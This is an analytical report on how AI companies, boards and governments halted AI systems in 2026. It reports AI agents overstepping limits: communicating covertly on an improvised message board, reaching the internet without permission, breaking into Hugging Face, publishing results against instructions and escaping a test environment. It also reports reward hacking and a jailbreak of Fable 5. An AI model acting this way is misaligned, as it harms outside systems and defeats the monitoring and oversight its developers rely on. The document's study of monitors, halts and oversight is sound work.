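Most non-users stay away from lack of interest rather than because they have weighed the risks. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), about a quarter of Americans said they used chatbots daily. About half did not use them at all, and 60 percent of those cited lack of interest, according to The Next Web (2026). This fits the earlier point that detachment can go with a lack of curiosity. A non-user who would approve a ban in a survey might not read a warning closely enough to order a halt.

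### Whether decision-makers are distant

The case for detachment depends on organizations finding decision-makers who don't use AI, which is becoming harder. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, a figure that combines all ranks. Gallup's 2025 surveys of American workers found that leaders used AI at work more often than employees who didn't manage anyone. A senior manager may therefore know less than the staff about a particular system but still be used to AI and depend on it.

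Boards of directors are more likely to be distant from AI because they know little about it. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, most of the directors and executives who responded said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. This kind of distance makes it harder to judge a warning.

In companies that build AI, even the staff who develop and check a model may depend on it. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code for their own programming. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have intervened less simply because the agent needed less help. But if Anthropic had to withdraw the model behind Claude Code, the engineers investigating the fault would also lose the tool they normally use to write and check code.

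## Halts inside AI companies in 2026

OpenAI had to decide several times in 2026 whether to stop models that its own staff were building, testing or using. The best-documented decisions concern the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's published accounts show roughly who noticed what and when, but they name almost nobody and give hardly any of the reasons staff had at the time.

### A model that staff had to give up

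An earlier halt, at OpenAI, went better. Some staff had been using a model that could work unaided for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it kept trying to get around its limits where earlier models had stopped. It once published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

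OpenAI doesn't say whether the users raised the alarm themselves or who ordered the pause, so this is only weak evidence that embedded users will give up a valuable tool. Conditions also favoured a pause, because access had been limited from the start and few people can have come to depend on the model.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to let the model continue. That leaves the decision with the person who wants the work finished. Relying on the user looks like the weakest part of the arrangement, since most of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through. OpenAI reports no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, and has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

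### From the first sighting to the stop

The events that led to the Hugging Face incident began in May, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during training runs started leaving each other messages in a shared software service. Some also reached the internet without permission. Similar behaviour later appeared in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran this test with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full capabilities. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day.

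| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
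| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | Blocked ExploitGym entirely and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the June run continue. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because agents in several later runs took part. But somebody would then have had to decide whether to restart it, and the question might have reached people who knew what the other team had seen in May.

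The restart on 7 July may have mattered more. Responders had removed exposed credentials and blocked the weakness they knew about, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. They dealt with the damaged service, and then the tests that had damaged it resumed. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

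For several days, OpenAI investigated the break-in at Hugging Face without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. Fortune (2026) reports that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

After deciding to stop, OpenAI took until 25 July to end all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. Four days later it shut down one more saved copy from the same family, which staff had missed in an earlier sweep. When a company runs many copies of a model for different purposes, an order to stop "the model" may miss some of them.

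The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. This could easily be coincidence, since agents work every day. Even so, the first person to judge a weekend alert may be whoever is on call, even if someone else has the formal authority to decide.

### The verdicts

OpenAI judges itself mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is limited reassurance, because responders had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and had let the run continue.

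Outside commentators were harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blamed incident response in its title. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. More precisely, some of its staff knew, and that did not inform anyone deciding about a halt.

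Other critics objected to the popular description of the agents as "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They want investigators to examine management's decisions and the environment the models ran in. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, makes a similar point about the freedom OpenAI gave its agents to choose how to pursue a task. The objection applies especially to halts, because it was people who decided to let the June run continue and to restart the tests in July.

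The most serious accusation, against OpenAI's executives, appears in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, which reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. According to messages the newspaper had seen, two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, concluded that the company should replace its management.

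### Habituation near the work, ignorance above it

These events could show people near the work growing used to warnings, or people above them not hearing the warnings at all.

Habituation is plausible because OpenAI's staff had often seen similar behaviour. The company describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through an unintended shortcut, as common in training and testing. Most cases are as trivial as looking up the answer on a public website. A responder who had seen dozens of these might not worry about another.

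But a simpler explanation for the decision of 27 June is that responders traced what looked like hacking to a hacking test. In the terms of the earlier worked example, harmless and harmful alerts looked much alike, so even a fresh and suspicious observer could have got it wrong. This similarity may also explain why OpenAI paused the long-running model but let this run continue, since a model that evades its limits is obviously misbehaving in ordinary office work but can look diligent in a hacking test.

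Normalization of deviance also requires repeated warnings that people examined and accepted, as the shuttle engineers did flight after flight. OpenAI has disclosed only one sighting and one decision to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report leaves out employees' reasoning, which would settle the matter. If employees wrote "agents always do this", that would point to habit, while "expected in this test" would point to an honest misreading.

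There is better evidence that people higher up did not know, at least on 5 July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware" of the agents' covert communication at that point, although on-call responders had traced an alert to the message board only eight days earlier. Those responders presumably worked in or near the same part of the company as the people who handled the July incident. If so, the information got lost between colleagues doing much the same job, as well as between ranks. Structural secrecy can result from a poor handover between two weekend shifts, as well as from the more familiar problem of reports losing detail on their way up to the board.

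This explanation also suits the company, because it means that nobody knowingly took a risk, but it doesn't fit the New York Times report well. Executives who had read a warning about poor monitoring may not have known about the message board, but they knew they might fail to notice something like it. If the report is accurate, they were in much the same position as the NASA headquarters officials who received a full briefing on the O-rings and let the flights continue. Sending the executives more information might have changed little while the release date stayed fixed.

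Daily use explains even less. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that led the break-in, so the responders of 27 June had probably never worked with it, and they had no obvious stake in it. They were close to the evidence but apparently not users of the model, which is roughly the combination favored in the case for detachment, yet they let the model run. This was one decision by a few people in a confusing situation, but it doesn't support the idea that non-users stop a model more readily.

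### The alert of 20 September

In a second escape, on Sunday 20 September, the halting process failed at a different step. An internal research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had tried to keep offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

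Detection had improved greatly since May, but the means of stopping was now the weak point. The automatic shutdown failed, and an operator more willing to order a halt would not have made it work. In June, nobody had reported any difficulty in stopping the run, but on-call staff judged that they did not need to stop it.

The broken shutdown doesn't explain the whole delay, because stopping the run by hand eventually worked. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic system had dealt with it, failed to find a manual switch quickly, or spent the time working out whether the alert was real. The repair depends on the cause. If the person trusted a shutdown that hadn't happened, the company needs a display that shows whether the run is still going, but if they lacked permission, it needs a clearer rule.

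By then, OpenAI had a rule that staff should pause a run if they could not rule out danger within 30 minutes of an alert. The rule seems to have applied here, and if so, the run overshot the limit by about two hours. The known harm was slight, since the model was only trying to answer a research question. But two and a half hours is a long time given how fast agents can act. In July, agents had gone from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several systems in under 13 hours.

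### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI's leaders also stopped much larger pieces of work. Immediately after the July discovery, the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

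OpenAI had a second reason for caution, unrelated to Hugging Face. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported three days later that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" with a new model. Many Astra jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, and the company delayed the model's release.

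The pause after the September escape was broader. TechSpot reported that in late September OpenAI announced it was suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

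It is unclear which individuals made these decisions, because OpenAI used "we" throughout its August announcement. Under the company's procedures, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. The leadership therefore probably decided, but OpenAI has not said who first proposed the pauses or whether anyone opposed them. It presented both pauses as its own choice, not as compliance with a government order.

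These pauses are the best evidence from 2026 that people far above the daily work will order an expensive halt. OpenAI says that its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the leaders were distant from the daily work mainly in rank. By August they had detailed information about what had gone wrong, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was telling a journalist that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They had backed the models they were pausing. They may also be heavy users of AI, as leaders in other workplaces often are. These cases do not separate the effect of not using a system from the effects of rank, information or public embarrassment.

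Public embarrassment must have mattered. Before the break-in became public, a pause would have delayed OpenAI's work and brought it little credit. Afterwards, carrying on could have driven away customers and led to regulation. The same leaders might therefore have decided differently in June on the same technical evidence.

It is also unclear how much the August pause achieved. Another model escaped about a month after OpenAI announced the pause, so the new safeguards were not good enough. But staff learned of the September escape within minutes, whereas in the spring agents had communicated for weeks before anyone with authority understood what was happening. A pause can be worthwhile if it improves detection, even if it doesn't prevent the next failure.

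Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, arguing in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Axios remarked that neither company was stopping, despite the talk of slowing down. TechSpot noted that by late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

### New rules for stopping

The most concrete change is OpenAI's 30-minute rule. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Staff who answer may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

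The new rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's managers felt the night before the Challenger launch. The default is now to stop, and anyone who wants to continue must supply the evidence. On 27 June responders had confirmed that agents were using an improvised message board, so under the new rule they could hardly have called the alert false.

The rule causes more needless stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which 5 are real, and that staff can clear 80 percent of the harmless ones in half an hour. The rule would then cause 19 needless pauses a year, which a large company can easily tolerate if they are short. It will catch all 5 real dangers only if staff never clear one by mistake. Someone who dreads losing a week's run may find weak evidence "conclusive", much as the loan officers in the earlier study avoided downgrades that would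 bring in reviewers. The rule also depends on a monitor detecting the problem first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so companies will always be tempted to trim it.

OpenAI has also promised to clarify decision rights for incidents in which a model misbehaves, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its own account suggests why this was necessary. In June, on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but the account does not identify whom they advised or who could have overruled them. Including restarts is sensible, given what followed the one on 7 July. But the August report only promised this clarity, which will be of little use to on-call staff until the decision rights are written down.

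In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A run without adequate documentation would then stop by default, so nobody would need the courage to order a halt. But the people who want the run to continue will probably write the documentation, and they may reassure themselves with it, as NASA's engineers did with their O-ring analyses.

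Warnings from staff still matter because monitors will miss things. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in mid-September that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. Within about three weeks, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, which may have made some colleagues wary of using the process.

### Whether to keep a separate risk team

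OpenAI has also broken up its Preparedness team. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, this team did the technical work of testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them and forecasting risks. It sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group and recommended changes. This work could inform a decision to halt, but the team had no formal power to order one.

The main argument for a separate team is that it would be independent, like the technical authority the Columbia investigators proposed for NASA. Specialists spread across product teams answer to managers with deadlines. Research on teams and whistleblowing also supports keeping the specialists together.

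The argument against a separate team is that it knows mostly what others tell it. The first people at OpenAI to see the message board were an internal team, and their observation did not reach the leaders who needed it. A separate risk department might not have heard about it either. OpenAI's technical report says that recognizing this kind of behaviour can require expertise from the alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). A separate team can also encourage everyone else to regard danger as somebody else's job, whereas Raemon demands that everyone in a position of power be ready to stop.

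An organization can get some of both advantages by placing risk specialists with the developers while keeping the specialists' pay, promotion and reporting line separate, an arrangement close to that of federal bank examiners. The effect of the break-up therefore depends largely on whom the former members now report to. If they report to the managers responsible for release dates, OpenAI has brought its specialists closer to the evidence but made them less independent.

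### An outside judgment of Anthropic

Singh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 20 October 2026, shows how much such access can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low, and METR's best guess was that this was right.

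But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. This weakens Anthropic's August argument for not pausing. A company can rely on good safeguards again when it builds a stronger model, but if the risk is low only because its models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each stronger model removes some of the protection.

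METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have had less reason to call for a halt than one who had also seen some of the private evidence.

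METR could judge better than most outsiders because it had seen unpublished evidence and did not have to sell the models. But it could offer only a best guess, and it had no authority to stop anything. When it published its review, the assessment it was checking described Anthropic's models as they had been three months earlier.

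## Halts ordered by boards and governments

Unlike METR, boards of directors and governments can sometimes stop an AI company's models, although most of their members neither build AI systems nor rely on the ones they judge. They seldom see the evidence first-hand, and they need other people to carry out their orders.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This is the best-known case of outside directors at an AI company overruling the people who worked there, although the board did not halt any system.

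The board's legal power was clear. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors in the business, including Microsoft, had no vote on who ran the nonprofit. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. Three of them did not work at the company and depended on insiders for much of what they knew. Helen Toner, one of the three, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The fourth, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had given the others much of their evidence.

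The decision lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and had reason to fear it would collapse. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

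A law firm that later reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted it. Staff were defending a leader and their own shares, and the directors had given them almost no reasons for the removal. A two-week pause in training would affect staff much less, and OpenAI's leaders ordered pauses of that kind in 2026 without any reported revolt. Still, Raemon had warned eight months before the removal that researchers who disagreed with a halt could continue their work at another company, and OpenAI's board could not stop staff from following Altman.

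### The ban on Claude in American agencies

Federal employees had much less power to resist an order. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government objected to those limits and cited no fault in Claude that its users could have noticed.

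According to FedScoop, a news site about government technology, President Trump told every agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's products but also mentioned a six-month phase-out. Staff at the Commerce Department had been using Claude to write analytical reports, and staff at a national laboratory had been using it to help with coding. GSA, which runs much of federal purchasing, removed Anthropic from its main list of suppliers and from the government's shared AI site. The Treasury, NASA and others told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's tools or planned to.

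At the Department of Health and Human Services, thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an agency leader told The Hill (2026). Staff were "really upset with how quickly" it happened, and some lost their work. An AI adviser at another agency said nobody had clear answers. Both officials were unnamed, and their accounts are evidence of problems in some places but not of how most staff felt.

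The users complied anyway. The health department's leader conceded that equivalent tools were available, and their availability must have helped, as it did for the water-utility crews. An employer that controls the accounts can also end a system's use without persuading anyone. But the haste probably did more harm than good. Nobody had said that Claude was harming the department's work, so allowing a few days to export files would have done little damage. In a real emergency, a few hours might be too long, and staff would lose less if they routinely kept copies of their work outside the system.

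A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in late March, after several agencies had already begun to switch. Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic over the risks of its models. By late April, the company was working closely on a new policy for testing advanced AI with officials at Commerce and the Treasury, two of the departments that had been using or dropping Claude.

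### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the government ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

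The order was an export control, a rule on who may receive a product, and it did not formally require Anthropic to switch anything off for Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether officials expected the partial halt they ordered to become a complete one.

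Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can yet prevent such jailbreaks completely.

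The government's account is less detailed. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official thought the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. If that was the main reason for the halt, officials were judging Anthropic as well as the model. Distrust can justify a halt when only the developer can see how serious a fault is. But outsiders cannot assess that reason without knowing what Anthropic did.

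The evidence turned out to be a report from Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company repeated the test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

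A test that weak models also pass reveals little about whether a strong model is unusually dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a jailbroken Fable 5 would give attackers something new. Seeing Fable 5 write the exploit should raise that estimate to about 36 percent if only one in five harmless models could write it, but leave it at 10 percent if all of them could. The report did usefully show that someone could get past part of the safeguards. But officials could have run the same prompts on older models before sending the letter, or asked Anthropic to.

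This account of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The case for acting first and checking later is also stronger than the company acknowledged in its statement. Even a 10 percent chance of a large attack on banks or hospitals might justify taking a model offline for a few days. Keeping it offline for nearly three weeks is harder to justify, as is withholding the reasons from the people best able to test them.

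The government had at least a plausible claim to the power it used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, and the government published neither the order nor its legal basis.

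The order stayed in effect until officials chose to lift it. On 26 June they allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). They withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people.

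In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending software. The gain in safety looks small, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argued that the government could not easily sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

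### From one halt to a system of permission

The June order also changed how OpenAI behaved. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It complied without being sent a letter like the one Anthropic received, because it had just seen the effect of that letter. About two weeks later, it received approval for a broad launch.

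Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is now "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The Center for American Progress paper accepts that halting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can use an unwritten power to punish enemies or favour a company in which his family has invested.

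The administration finished the programme's rules in August but did not publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the rules cover, who may read them, and whether they prevent companies from sharing models with other governments. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Outsiders don't know which models these were or why officials acted, so they can't tell whether the decisions prevented disasters or only delayed harmless products.

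### A request to pause cryptography research

In VandeHei's main story, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that breaks codes and intercepts communications, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal the results.

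NSA officials do not build these models, but they know the subject at least as well as the companies do. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models. Like the federal bank examiners, its officials are distant from the systems but well informed. But they have an interest of their own. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant findings. An agency that breaks codes could gain a good deal from knowing about a weakness before anybody else.

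Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement does not contradict the Reuters report, since a company could sign it while its research was on hold, but it suggests that the companies had doubts about stopping for long.

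The companies' reasons for doubt are fairly good. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a pause leaves them for someone else to find. One of the Reuters sources said the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If the same gap applies to code-breaking, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. The pause does give organizations more time to adopt newer encryption without these weaknesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, so two months is only part of the time needed.

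It is also unclear what the NSA could do if a company refused. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. For now the arrangement relies on the companies' consent. Sam Altman gave his on a podcast, saying that the government should make the decisions about such sensitive work. Some researchers inside the companies were frustrated. One source said that cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

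### Government algorithms that officials cancelled

Older and simpler systems provide many more examples. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden et al., 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In about half of the cases, the agency acted partly because it doubted that the system worked well. Protests, press investigations and lawsuits also prompted many cancellations, often in combination.

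The agencies' doubts are mild evidence against the idea that organizations can't give up a tool they have adopted. But the collection includes only systems that somebody stopped, so it cannot show how many similar systems kept running despite equally serious problems, or whether insiders stop bad systems sooner than outsiders do.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an insider's warning can go unheeded. The scheme compared people's welfare claims with their yearly income from tax records, and often assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, this method spread the income over all 26 fortnights and counted them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then demanded money that many people did not owe.

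Colleen Taylor, an officer who checked these cases, understood the fault because she worked with the system every day. She wrote to the head of her department about the errors in early 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, because of a lawsuit it was about to concede.

Courts can also halt a system without understanding it in detail. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to predict who might be committing welfare fraud. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so the judges could not check it. They treated this as a reason to stop, ruling that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's privacy. The state did not appeal. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the court put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. This approach works best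 when a needless stop does little harm, which was probably true here because Dutch officials could still investigate fraud by other means.

### How distant orders depend on cooperation

Officials who want to halt an advanced AI model need its developers' help, first of all with information, whereas a court can rely on a government to obey it. The NSA learned of the progress in code-breaking from the companies, and the Commerce Department's order followed a report by researchers at another company. A developer that expects each disclosure to bring a halt has the same reason to withhold information as the bank lenders had to avoid downgrades.

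Officials also need someone to carry out the order. Only Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, and it did so within hours, though it said the government was wrong. The Commerce Department had no such power over Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that had passed the same test. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert whom Reuters interviewed, expects the NSA's restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

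Alternatives can make a halt easier or harder, depending on who has them. Substitute tools helped the health department's staff stop using Claude, but OpenAI's employees could defy their board because Microsoft would let them continue their work there. An organization planning for a halt would therefore also want rival developers to agree not to take over the suspended work.

Legislation could at least settle who has the authority. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided the government discloses the order and courts can review it. Congress could perhaps also have the power to override the order. The center describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set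 out in law. The company challenged the June evidence in a blog post, but with such a process it could have done so before a judge. The judge would still have needed someone who understood the models to explain what the test meant.
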